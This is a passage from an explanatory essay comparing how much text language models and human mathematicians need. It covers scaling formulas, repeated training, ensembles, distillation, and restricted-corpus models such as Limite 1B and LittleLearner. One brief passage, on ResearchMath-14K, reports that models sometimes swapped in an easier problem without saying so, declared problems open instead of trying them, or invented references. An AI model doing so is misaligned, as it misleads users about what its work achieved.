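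The researchers also hid other cues, such as which surfaces would bear weight. Knoche reports that when they masked the main visual cues about objects together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorizing moves. In a smaller game, hiding most of these cues had little effect on a learning program, because it had never relied on them. People still had their general understanding of space and cause, even in the hardest version.

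The experiment shows that prior knowledge can speed up learning tenfold, at least in a game full of familiar objects. Mathematicians also depend on prior knowledge. For example, a doctoral student who opens a book on algebraic geometry already knows what a polynomial is and roughly what sort of argument to expect. Most of that knowledge came from earlier mathematics, which is already included in the estimate of 44 million tokens. The estimate leaves out what students bring from childhood, such as ordinary language and a sense of space and number. A model trained only on mathematical papers would lack this, so it might learn less from the same pages than a student does.

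Knoche also points out that people probably rehearse in their heads. A brain seems to build a model of the world and try out actions inside it, so one real experience can support a lot of learning. Some game-playing programs already do this. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of each game and plans with it, and after about two hours of play it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly on others, mainly those that require long exploration before any reward. In Private Eye it scored about 100 points, compared with roughly 70,000 for people.

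Rehearsal suits mathematics unusually well because someone who works through a special case on paper is applying the actual rules of algebra, whereas a driver rehearsing a junction relies on a mental picture that may be wrong. A machine can also rehearse mathematics, by calculating or by testing a formal proof in Lean, without first learning an imperfect model of the world. If rehearsal explains much of what people get from a small amount of text, a system that trains only by predicting text will be at a disadvantage.

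Knoche compares the brain's synapses, which he estimates at about 150 trillion, slightly more than Patel does, with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. AI companies have had plenty of text and limited computing power, so they have trained relatively small models on enormous amounts of data. Animals, by contrast, can experience only so much in a lifetime, so evolution favoured very large brains that learn as much as possible from each observation. Knoche accepts that models lack some useful methods, but expects most of the remedies to use more computation for each piece of data.

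Counting one synapse as one parameter is only a convention, and Patel's formula describes models trained in the usual way. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that extremely large networks might generalize much better if trained on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with unusually large adjustments at each step. This approach would suit a mathematical corpus, but it is only a proposed experiment.

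### Byrnes's replies

In the comments on Knoche's post, Byrnes agrees that comparing thirty hours of driving lessons with the vast training data of a self-driving car is unfair. Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets thirty hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive this way, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of the much harder methods that Waymo and Tesla chose. If Byrnes is right, the brain can do something that no known algorithm can, even with the same data.

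Knoche replies that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, would have perhaps a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person. This larger model would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current onboard computer. Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing but doesn't expect them to be exotic.

Byrnes is also unconvinced by the appeal to rehearsal. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, trained on 40 million games. Even if it needed only a hundred of them to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes says, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. Besides, people replaying a memory or imagining a chess game pay little attention to their surroundings, so rehearsal takes up time they could have spent on new experience.

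The estimate for mathematicians supports Byrnes here. A student reads and hears 44 million tokens, and private thought adds 110 million, for a total of about 150 million. Even with a lifetime of ordinary language included, the total stays below 400 million. Conscious rehearsal is too slow to close a gap of a factor of thousands. Another commenter suggested that people might unconsciously run much faster simulations, which would change the total, but Byrnes did not find this plausible.

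Like Patel, Byrnes cites blind and deafblind people as evidence that the senses are not the explanation. Knoche calculates that by age twelve, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a 40-trillion-token training corpus contains. Gwern considers such totals meaningless because most of what people see is repetitive, as when someone sits in a room staring at a screen. Very little of this visual information concerns mathematics, whatever the right total is.

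Byrnes concedes that the picture of the brain as a gigantic language model "hangs together" but thinks it is wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life, and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model. Knoche doubts that the brain has a better learning rule than the standard method of training networks, because the biologically realistic rules proposed so far don't perform as well on large models. But Byrnes expects the better algorithm to be one that nobody has found yet.

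In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), the psychologists Han and McClelland compared people and language models trained on the same very small set of statements. They taught 72 people an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. The participants saw statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and marked them true or false. They then judged every possible pair, in both orders. Han and McClelland also further trained three open language models, each with about 70 billion parameters, on the same statements.

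People needed ten repetitions on average to pass 90% accuracy, and the models needed 35. The difference was larger in the final test, where people answered 86 to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the ranking they had learned. The models answered 73 to 79% correctly and did no better than chance when a pair appeared in reverse order. Han and McClelland excluded people who hadn't learned the original statements, which raises the human scores. The models' learning speed also depended on the training settings.

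The most successful people had turned the separate statements into one ordered list, although nobody had told them to. The models matched them only when the researchers put such a list in the prompt. Yet when the original statements were in the prompt and the parameters stayed fixed, the models learned them in two repetitions, faster than people did. A trained model can thus learn quickly from its prompt, but training stores knowledge in its parameters more slowly and less flexibly. Mathematics constantly requires the kind of reorganization that the best human learners did, because a theorem is of little use to someone who can't restate it from the other direction or combine it with another.

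The mathematical version of Byrnes's driving test would give a learning program the language and experience of an ordinary upbringing, followed by 44 million tokens of mathematics and 9,000 hours of practice. No known program has become a research mathematician with only this much data and practice. Developers have had little reason to try, since text has been plentiful and they gain more by using all of it, so the absence of a success is weaker evidence here than it is for driving. Human mathematicians show that a few tens of millions of tokens are enough for a brain that has already had a childhood, but present training methods may need far more to learn the same mathematics.

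## Training experiments with a fixed supply of text

A developer who has little text but plenty of computing power can build a larger model, train it on the same text many times, combine several models, or have a model write new text based on the original. Researchers have measured how much text each method saves. Nearly all used ordinary web pages, so most of the results apply to mathematics only by analogy.

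### How much text a larger model can save

Most estimates start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded each model's loss, which is its average penalty per token. The formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, a model they then built to test their findings:

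*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants chosen to fit the results, and α and β determine how quickly the two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. If β is 0.37, for example, ten times as much text cuts the third term to about 43% of its previous value.

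Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to make do with less text. The best split is the one at which a small shift in either direction no longer lowers the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the calculus, which comes down to this condition:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

At that point the size term is β/α times the text term, so together they equal (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β. Now suppose the model grows without limit. The size term vanishes, and the text term alone can rise to the old total before the loss is any worse than it was. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of text that gives the same loss, then

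*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the corrected exponents for Hoffmann's formula, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, unlimited model size can reduce the text needed by at most a factor of 7.1. Changing either exponent by its standard error of 0.02 keeps this factor between 6.6 and 7.8. Hoffmann's original exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, gave a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's group confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

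Under the corrected formula, the recommended model for 100 billion tokens, about the size of the published mathematical literature, has 4.8 billion parameters. Its predicted loss is 2.222, of which 1.817 is unavoidable, 0.208 comes from the model's size and 0.197 from the limited text. An infinitely large model would need only 14 billion tokens to reach the same loss. A model ten times the recommended size would achieve much of this saving, needing 3.5 times less text, and one a hundred times the recommended size would need 5.3 times less.

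All of this, like Patel's figure of about a tenfold saving, assumes that the model's size already suits its training text. Many commercial models are much smaller than that, because small models are cheap to run. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put current practice at up to 2,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens has that 2,000-to-1 ratio, and nearly all its avoidable loss comes from its small size. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match its loss with 58 billion tokens, about 170 times fewer.

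These limits apply to only one way of training. The formula describes results from a particular kind of network, with particular settings, trained on text that was mostly new to it, and a different method would have different constants. When Kim and colleagues changed the settings to suit a small corpus, the exponent for model size was 1.02 instead of 0.34. The formula also assumes that extra text helps a large model as much as a small one. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative in which size and text interact. On one large set of training runs, the alternative's errors were about a third as large as Chinchilla's when extrapolating to bigger models, and less than half as large when extrapolating to more text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that Chinchilla's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the fitted runs, and the limits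 here extrapolate to an infinitely large model.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest change to the method is to train on the text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how much repeated text helps. In their largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

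Further passes helped less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues described the decline with a second formula, which converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

*F* = *U* + *U* × *r* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*r*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimated that repeated training on a corpus is equivalent to one pass over *U* + *rU*(1 − e^(−*R*/*r*)) tokens of fresh text, where *U* is the number of tokens in the corpus, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *r* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. For 100 billion tokens of mathematics, four passes would be equivalent to 370 billion fresh tokens, and the limit would be 1.6 trillion.

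The ceiling is too high for ordinary training, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. A model that sees the same pages too often starts to memorize them and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Kim and colleagues observed this and pointed out that Muennighoff's group had left most such runs out of their fit. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, November 2026) reported that with 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, the loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. By Muennighoff's formula, that many passes would be equivalent to having seven to ten times as much text. Larger models started to overfit sooner, which makes it harder to combine a very large model with many passes.

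### Regularization and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, and first tried training larger models for more passes over the text. The models soon overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger regularization, which means techniques that discourage memorizing. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero. The best strength for their larger models was about 30 times the usual setting. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones. Extrapolating the trend to an infinitely large model gives a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model without the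 change. The ordinary method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43.

Their second step was to build ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same text, from different random starting values and with the pages in a different order. The models' predictions are then averaged. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text. The headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size, and it relies on one extrapolation based on another. The loss at that limit is 3.17, which means that the typical probability the system gives to the correct next token rises from 2.4% to 4.2%.

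Yang and colleagues explain why averaging helps, and why it can't help indefinitely. In a simplified mathematical model of training, they show that the error of an ensemble of *K* models is

shared error + (error of one model − shared error)/*K*

The shared error is common to all the models, chiefly because they learned from the same text. The rest varies randomly between models, and averaging divides it by the number of models. In this theory, the shared error falls only when the corpus grows. More compute brings an ensemble closer to the best result its corpus allows, with diminishing returns. The accompanying experiments with real language models support at least the benefit of averaging. An average of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide that took the same total compute to train.

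Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest, has pushed these methods further. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen pages wins. The track for unlimited compute opened on 26 February 2026 with a single model at 3.402. An ensemble of eight reached 3.264 the next day, and by 19 March the record was 3.045. At that point Q Labs announced that ten models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched the loss a standard model would normally need a billion tokens, ten times as many, to reach. The record of 3.001, set on 23 April, took 68 hours on 32 processors. That is nearly 30,000 times the compute of a single ordinary pass over the text, based on the contest's own measure of its baseline.

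*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reached 12.9 times, the highest figure by June 2026, with a loss of 2.987. Its method produces many models from each training run. The training program repeatedly raises the size of its adjustments, which moves the model away from one solution, then lowers it so that the model settles into another. It saves a copy each time the model settles. After a warm-up, each new copy is also trained to match the predictions of the copy before it. A small program then chooses how much weight to give each copy, using text that none of them trained on. It often gives more weight to copies that are mediocre by themselves but get right what the others get wrong.

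This procedure needed only about 56 passes over the text to match a conventional ensemble whose members had made 256 in total. But even this method is close to levelling off. Mandal and colleagues achieved a twelvefold saving after 256 passes, and only a 12.9-fold saving after 960.

### New text from the same corpus

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues showed that a single small model can keep most of the benefit. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new model, an eighth of the ensemble's total size, on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble. The best single model of this size had previously reached 3.57.

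More surprisingly, the teacher doesn't have to be better than the student. When Kim and colleagues used a single model to teach a fresh model of the same size, the student easily beat its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large model. The teacher had learned only from the 200 million tokens, so the text it generated contained no outside information.

Nobody is certain why this works. Kim and colleagues favour a theory that the student in effect combines what it learns from the text with what its teacher learned, like a two-member ensemble. Mandal and colleagues train copies on each other's probabilities instead of on written text, and suggest that those probabilities show which wrong tokens were nearly right. Removing that step from their method raised the loss from 3.003 to 3.028. Mixing in real text seems to matter in Kim's version, since other researchers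 have found that models can get worse when they train on their own output.

For mathematics, this means a system could learn more from a fixed corpus by writing about it, even without a checker for correctness. Training on machine-written text goes slightly beyond the prediction-only reading of "text alone", but it adds no outside information. So far, the improvement has been in predicting web pages. A model that trains on its own plausible but false proofs could easily get better at imitating mathematicians without getting better at mathematics.

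A model can also be trained first on artificial text that is unrelated to the corpus but might teach useful habits, a method known as pre-pretraining. For example, long strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed could teach a model to keep track of nested structure. Earlier studies reported that pre-pretraining helped models learn language. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested it in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026) with 100 million tokens of real text and a fixed compute budget. However, they got a lower loss by using all the compute for repeated passes over the real text than with any of the artificial warm-ups they tried.

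Two of the artificial sets did help with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text when the warm-up was added to the normal budget instead of taken out of it, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also traced one earlier success to an unlucky choice of starting values. They reproduced the gain of about 5% under the original settings, but with different starting values the ordinary model improved enough to eliminate the difference. The models also lost what they had learned from the artificial text once training moved on to real text.

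A warm-up might still work better for mathematics than for web pages, because proofs rely more on exact structure. Stern and colleagues mention a concurrent study with larger models that found gains on practical tests but not in the loss.

### The one test on mathematical text

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on mathematics, where they found their largest saving in data, 17.5-fold. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta that already had general pretraining, and trained it further on mathematical web pages. Their own models could use only 4 billion of the collection's 73 billion tokens, while a comparison model trained on the whole collection with settings from an earlier study. They tested the models on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (school competition problems) and MathQA (multiple-choice questions).

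| Training on mathematical pages | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 6.9% | 35.1% | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, earlier study's settings | 38.4% | 14.4% | 39.0% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, better settings and repeated passes | 44.1% | 19.7% | 42.6% | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight such models | 53.0% | 23.5% | 45.3% | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, earlier study's settings | 49.5% | 23.4% | 44.8% | 39.2% |

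The ensemble, trained on roughly 4 billion tokens, did slightly better than the model trained on all 73 billion, and the 17.5 is the ratio of those two amounts. But about half of the ensemble's improvement over the first 4-billion-token model came from repeated passes and better settings, chiefly updating the parameters after smaller batches of text. The 73-billion-token model did not get the same tuning. With it, that model might have scored several points higher, which would have made the data saving smaller.

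The result also gives little evidence about learning mathematics from scratch, because Llama had already learned to read, and to solve more than a quarter of the school problems, from a vast amount of outside text. The experiment does show that, at least for school problems, a model can learn far more from a few billion tokens of mathematical text than it does through ordinary training. The mathematical literature contains many times that much text, most of it at a higher level.

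### Whether the gains add up

It would be tempting to multiply these results. A saving of 7 from unlimited size, 16 from unlimited repetition and 5 from Kim's ensembles would come to about 560. But the three figures overlap. Kim's models were already very large and already went over the text many times, and Muennighoff's ceiling is one that ordinary models never reach because they overfit first. The baselines differ as well:

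| Result | Outside text | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | Ordinary training with the best number of passes |
| Kim and colleagues, estimated limit | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times | The same |
| Q Labs, March 2026 | 100 million tokens | 10 times | A standard small language model |
| Mandal and colleagues, June 2026 | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times | The same |
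| Kim and colleagues, mathematics | 4 billion tokens after general pretraining | 17.5 times | One model trained on 73 billion tokens with untuned settings |

Some gains do build on each other. In Kim's experiments, regularization cut the text needed by a factor of 2.3, and ensembles cut it by a further factor of 2.3. Better network designs may add a little more. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a network that reuses its work on each token when it processes the next, and an ordinary network of the same size needs 1.38 times as much text to match it. If that gain carried over in full to the best Slowrun method, the total reduction would be a factor of nearly 18. The gain would probably shrink, because each new idea in the contest has had less avoidable loss left to remove.

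A bigger uncertainty is whether the saving holds at larger scales. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the saving stayed above fivefold. The trends for the different methods are almost parallel, so extrapolating them gives a constant saving at any size. However, 100 billion tokens is about 60 times the largest amount they tried, and Q Labs describes the behaviour of the Slowrun methods at larger scales as an open question. Copying Kim's best ensemble at that scale would mean training five models of 700 billion parameters each, with many passes over the same text. The evidence for repetition alone is stronger, because Muennighoff tested four passes over 44 billion tokens, which is within a factor of about two of the size of the published literature.

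Mathematical papers may also differ from web pages as training data. A web collection repeats the same facts in many forms, so a model that misses something on one page can often learn it from another, whereas a specialized lemma may appear in only one paper. That could make repeated passes over the text more valuable, or it could make the lemma easier to memorize without understanding. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that higher-quality text favours larger models for the same number of tokens, which would support a plan that relies on model size. None of the experiments establishes which of these effects would hold for research papers.

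The most serious limitation is what the experiments measure. Loss can fall because a model gets better at predicting notation and stock phrases, even if it gets no better at finding the one step that makes a proof work. The practical tests were easy, and none required a model to prove anything new. Mandal and colleagues used school science questions and questions about everyday physical tasks, and on those their saving rose to 16 times. But their average score was only 66.0%, against 64.4% for a conventional ensemble with a reported saving of 12.2 times, and each test had a margin of error of about a point.

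If the 13-fold saving is taken at face value, Qwen2.5-Math would have needed about 78 billion tokens instead of a trillion, which is within the range of estimates for the published literature. If a trillion tokens of mixed web mathematics were enough for some level of skill, the literature might therefore be enough too, provided the saving held at that scale.

Those 78 billion tokens are still about 1,800 times what a student reads and hears on the way to a doctorate. Closing the original gap with human learners would take almost four gains of this size multiplied together. Byrnes, commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, accepts that repeated passes are useful to anyone with plenty of compute and little data, but considers them "somewhat off-topic" in a comparison with people.

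The Slowrun allows a rough comparison between models and people given similar amounts of text. Its 100 million tokens contain slightly less text than the 100 million words that Knoche estimates a twelve-year-old has heard, and more than twice as much as the mathematics in a doctoral education. After 960 passes over that text, the best ensemble correctly answered 49% of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions.

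## Models trained on restricted mathematics

The Slowrun limits the amount of training text, while other experiments limit its content. Researchers have trained models almost entirely on mathematics, on nothing beyond primary-school material, on text from before 1931, and in a few cases on hardly any human mathematics. The full experiment would train a large model on the human research literature alone. None of these does that, but each comes close in some respect.

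### Limite 1B

The closest in subject matter is Limite 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that the company Paradigma released in September 2026. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, describe how they trained it from scratch on 237 billion tokens, with as little as possible besides mathematics:

| Part of the corpus | Share | Tokens | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with solutions | 46% | 109 billion | People and models |
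| Textbook-style chapters, lecture notes and tutorial dialogues | 19% | 45 billion | Models |
| Filtered web pages | 35% | 83 billion | People, with about 40% rewritten by models |

The training data included web pages mainly to expose the model to different writing styles. Limite still learned little outside its subject. When someone asked it to explain photosynthesis, it began to describe a cell that divides into two cells, each of which can divide again.

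Training Limite took an estimated 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting checked practice. Pretraining accounts for about 87% of this. The models that match Limite in competitions took between ten and a thousand times as much compute to train, by the same kind of estimate.

After pretraining, the model went through several further stages. During these stages, Prignano and colleagues tested it on AIME 2026, an American school competition with whole-number answers, and on ArXivMath, a set of questions from research papers that appeared in May 2026. A program can check the answers to both.

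| Stage | AIME 2026 | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, ordinary prompt | 3.33% | – |
| Pretraining only, prompt that starts a section of reasoning | 16.88% | – |
| Distillation from a 3-billion-parameter teacher | 81.67% | 20.08% |
| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 83.54% | 15.39% |
| First round of checked practice | 87.50% | 25.08% |
| Second round of checked practice | 87.40% | 24.14% |
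| More solutions from larger models | 91.35% | 23.52% |
| Third round of checked practice | 94.01% | 25.08% |

Distillation produced by far the largest improvement. The teacher model, VibeThinker-3B, generated 5.5 million solutions to publicly available problems, totaling about 26 billion tokens. Prignano and colleagues removed most of the solutions that didn't reach the known answer, and any in which the teacher guessed instead of finishing its reasoning. At every token, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher had assigned to its 32 most likely tokens.

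The table overstates this jump. The pretrained model could write at most 8,192 tokens per problem, while the distilled model averaged about 24,000 on the same competition. In a side experiment, Prignano and colleagues trained three copies of the pretrained model on another 6 billion tokens, many of them from reasoning traces, and averaged the copies' parameters. With the reasoning prompt and the same short limit, the score doubled to 34.06%. Pretraining had evidently taught the model more than its 3.33% score reflects, and part of what it learned from the teacher was to use that knowledge in long solutions.

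The later rows are also hard to compare with the earlier ones, because the last two stages allowed answers about twice as many tokens as the four before them. With the longer limit, the model scored 91.25% before any checked practice and 86.98% after two rounds of it. The first two rounds therefore seem to have taught it mainly to write shorter answers. Its average answer on AIME problems fell from about 33,000 tokens to 18,000.

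Progress then stalled, so Prignano and colleagues found the model's weakest topics and had two larger Qwen models write solutions to new problems on those topics. This raised the AIME score by about four points. For the last round of practice, they added a second network that estimates partway through an attempt how likely the attempt is to succeed, so that training can single out the steps that mattered.

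None of this later work helped with the research questions. From the first round of practice to the last, the score on BeyondAIME, a set of harder competition-style problems, rose from 65% to 74%, while the score on ArXivMath began and ended at 25.08%. By the end, the model was writing twice as much per research question, about 68,000 tokens on average.

GLM 5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, scored 56.67% on the same set. The comparison is rough, because that figure comes from an outside source and Prignano and colleagues graded their own runs with a different program after finding mistakes in the usual one. Google's Gemma 4 31B is a fairer comparison because they tested it themselves. It scored lower than Limite on AIME 2026, at 89.17%, but higher on ArXivMath, at 35.78%. VibeThinker-3B also scored almost five points higher than its student on the research questions, although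 the student had narrowly beaten it on AIME 2026.

One likely reason is that a competition problem needs only a small set of standard facts, while a research question may depend on definitions and theorems from anywhere in the literature. Limite's billion parameters can't hold much of that. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on machine-written training text, cites estimates that a language model can store between 2 and 3.6 bits of information per parameter, which would give Limite 2 to 4 billion bits. That is between 230 and 410 bits for each of the 9.2 million theorems that Alexander and colleagues extracted from papers, enough for a few lines of text if it is compressed very efficiently, and it leaves no room for knowing how to use the theorems. Prignano and colleagues warn that Limite may struggle with knowledge of the literature and with structured proofs.

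The comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of training data, though, because GLM and Gemma have far more parameters than Limite and their training also differed. Nobody seems to have trained a model of Gemma's size on Limite's corpus, which would show whether size or data matters more.

### Where Limite's knowledge came from

Limite learned competition mathematics from 237 billion tokens, but other models wrote at least a third of them, about 78 billion. Those 78 billion tokens are all of the textbook-style material and 40% of the web pages. The true share is higher because some of the problems and solutions are machine-written too. At most about 159 billion tokens are human-written, and only 50 billion of those come from web pages.

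The later stages relied on other models even more. Besides VibeThinker and the two larger Qwen models, the pairs of better and worse answers came from Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Limite. By the usual formula, training Qwen3-32B alone took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4,000 times Limite's total.

*It's All Training* describes a more extreme case, in general knowledge instead of mathematics. Its corpus, SYNTH, starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages, about 80 million tokens. That is less than twice what a mathematician reads and hears on the way to a doctorate. Two specially trained models turned these passages into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, about a thousand times the original. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH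 scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on ordinary text. The training of one of those models included about 17 passes through the whole English Wikipedia.

Nearly all of SYNTH counts as outside data, because one of its two writing models was a version of Google's Gemma 3, the other had learned to reason from a leading commercial system, and a Qwen model worked out the arithmetic. Counting only the source articles would make SYNTH look like a strong example of learning from little text. A fair test with mathematics textbooks would need a teacher model trained only on the original text, like the one Kim and colleagues used.

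Limite shows that a billion parameters are enough for competition mathematics at a very high level, and that a model can acquire this skill with very little general knowledge. When prompted to reason, the pretrained model already solved about one AIME problem in six, a high enough rate for checked practice to start without a teacher. It is unknown whether it would have reached that rate after training on only the human-written part of its data.

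### A model limited to primary school

LittleLearner comes much closer to having a bounded corpus, although its mathematics is elementary. Li and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can get beyond the level of its training text, so they needed a corpus whose level was clear. To build their 88-billion-token corpus, they discarded every web page on which more than 5% of the words are ones people usually learn after age 12. Google's Gemini model sorted a sample of pages by school level, and two smaller programs were trained on that sample to sort the rest. Using Gemini for the whole collection would have cost about $46 million. Further filters removed pages with algebraic notation, such as *x*² or an integral sign, and pages with terms typical of later school years.

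The filter was deliberately strict. On a set of textbook passages of known level, it kept only about 35% of the primary-school passages and none of the more advanced ones. On a second set, it kept 149 of 6,000 advanced passages, but the researchers read these and found only three with ideas that were clearly too advanced, such as negative temperatures.

Li and colleagues then trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on the filtered text, and models of the same sizes on unfiltered pages. They tested the models on artificial questions matched to the American school curriculum. After some training in how to answer questions, the largest restricted model solved 34.0% of the questions from primary-school grades, which end at about age 11, and 6.0% of those from later grades.

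Making the model larger helped a great deal with primary-school questions and a little with the next two grades. It made almost no difference in grade 8 (age about 13 or 14), where all three restricted models scored near the bottom. At the smallest size, the restricted model was better at primary-school mathematics than the unfiltered one, presumably because it didn't also have to use its few parameters for algebra and calculus. Limite may benefit from the same effect.

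Examples in the prompt did no better. Li and colleagues gave the model three worked solutions for each kind of primary-school question. Its primary-school score rose slightly, to 36.8%, and its score on later material was 5.9%. Step-by-step explanations of the method had no effect. The model couldn't learn slightly harder material from a short lesson, as a child who knows how to divide often can.

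Checked practice improved the primary-school results substantially and the later grades only modestly. It made no difference whether the practice questions came from the primary-school syllabus or from all grades, although the unfiltered model improved a good deal on the harder material with the same practice. This may be partly because, at each point, Li and colleagues used only questions that the model got right between 1 and 15 times out of 16, so it practised only types of problem that it could already solve sometimes.

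Even with 1,024 attempts at each question, the restricted model solved less than half as many grade 8 questions as the unfiltered model according to the paper's main text, or about two thirds as many according to its appendix. More attempts wouldn't have closed the gap, since the restricted model gained almost nothing between its 100th attempt and its 1,024th.

This is the clearest evidence so far that the level of the training text limits what a model can do, and that neither a larger model nor a modest amount of practice removes the limit. It makes it seem less likely that a system could start from textbooks and work its way up to research. But it is weaker evidence about a corpus that includes the research literature, which has plenty of examples at the level the system needs to reach. A new theorem often uses methods already in print. LittleLearner, by contrast, had never seen an equation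 with an *x* in it, and may have failed some questions because the notation was unfamiliar.

The experiment was also small: the model had five billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model this size may be worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Practice ran in segments of a few hundred steps. A much longer run, with problems that get harder very gradually, might get further, and they suggest using their model to test this.

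The model was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. It answered only a third of the primary-school questions correctly on the first attempt, after training on 88 billion tokens of text written at that level. Most of that text wasn't about mathematics, but a child learns the same material from a few million tokens of lessons and textbooks.

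Even this corpus was not completely free of outside influence, because Gemini had rewritten the examples that taught the model to answer questions. These came to about 46 million tokens and included 108,000 word problems with worked solutions. Li and colleagues could not turn either model into a coherent chatbot without including a little of this material in pretraining.

### Learning from failed attempts at open problems

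Fortnow complained that mathematicians publish the proof and leave out the failures. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test of whether failures are useful, though it uses a model's failures instead of a mathematician's. It collects 14,056 research problems from lists of open questions, workshop notes and papers. About 59% are still open and only 8% are fully solved.

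Researchers write these problems for readers who already know the context, so copying them out was not enough. Son and colleagues had one AI agent find each problem and a second add the missing definitions and assumptions, from the original paper and up to ten later ones. The average statement grew from 290 characters to 1,192, so about three quarters of its final length was added context. Four doctoral students in mathematics later reviewed a sample, and in 83% of their reviews they gave the statement full marks for clarity and completeness.

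Two open models then wrote 220,000 attempts at the problems. Son and colleagues read 100 of them and found that in 25 the model made no real attempt. In 21, it listed references and declared the problem open, and in the other four it replaced the problem with an easier one without saying so. They tested a firmer prompt, which told the model to make a serious attempt and mark the steps it couldn't complete. This cut the share of non-attempts from 22% to zero and the share of answers with invented references from 38% to 7%.

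The attempts were still nearly all wrong. Two of the strongest commercial models each judged a sample of 1,000 and rated 3.7% and 4.3% correct. For Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4, a more conventional training set, the figures were 78% and 92%.

Son and colleagues nevertheless used 77,000 of the attempts to train three small models that already had general pretraining and some tuning. For comparison, they trained the same models on two existing sets with about the same number of tokens. The figures below are average changes in percentage points:

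| Training set | Competition problems | Graduate and research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| DASD | +9.5 | 0.0 |
| ResearchMath | +6.9 | +2.1 |

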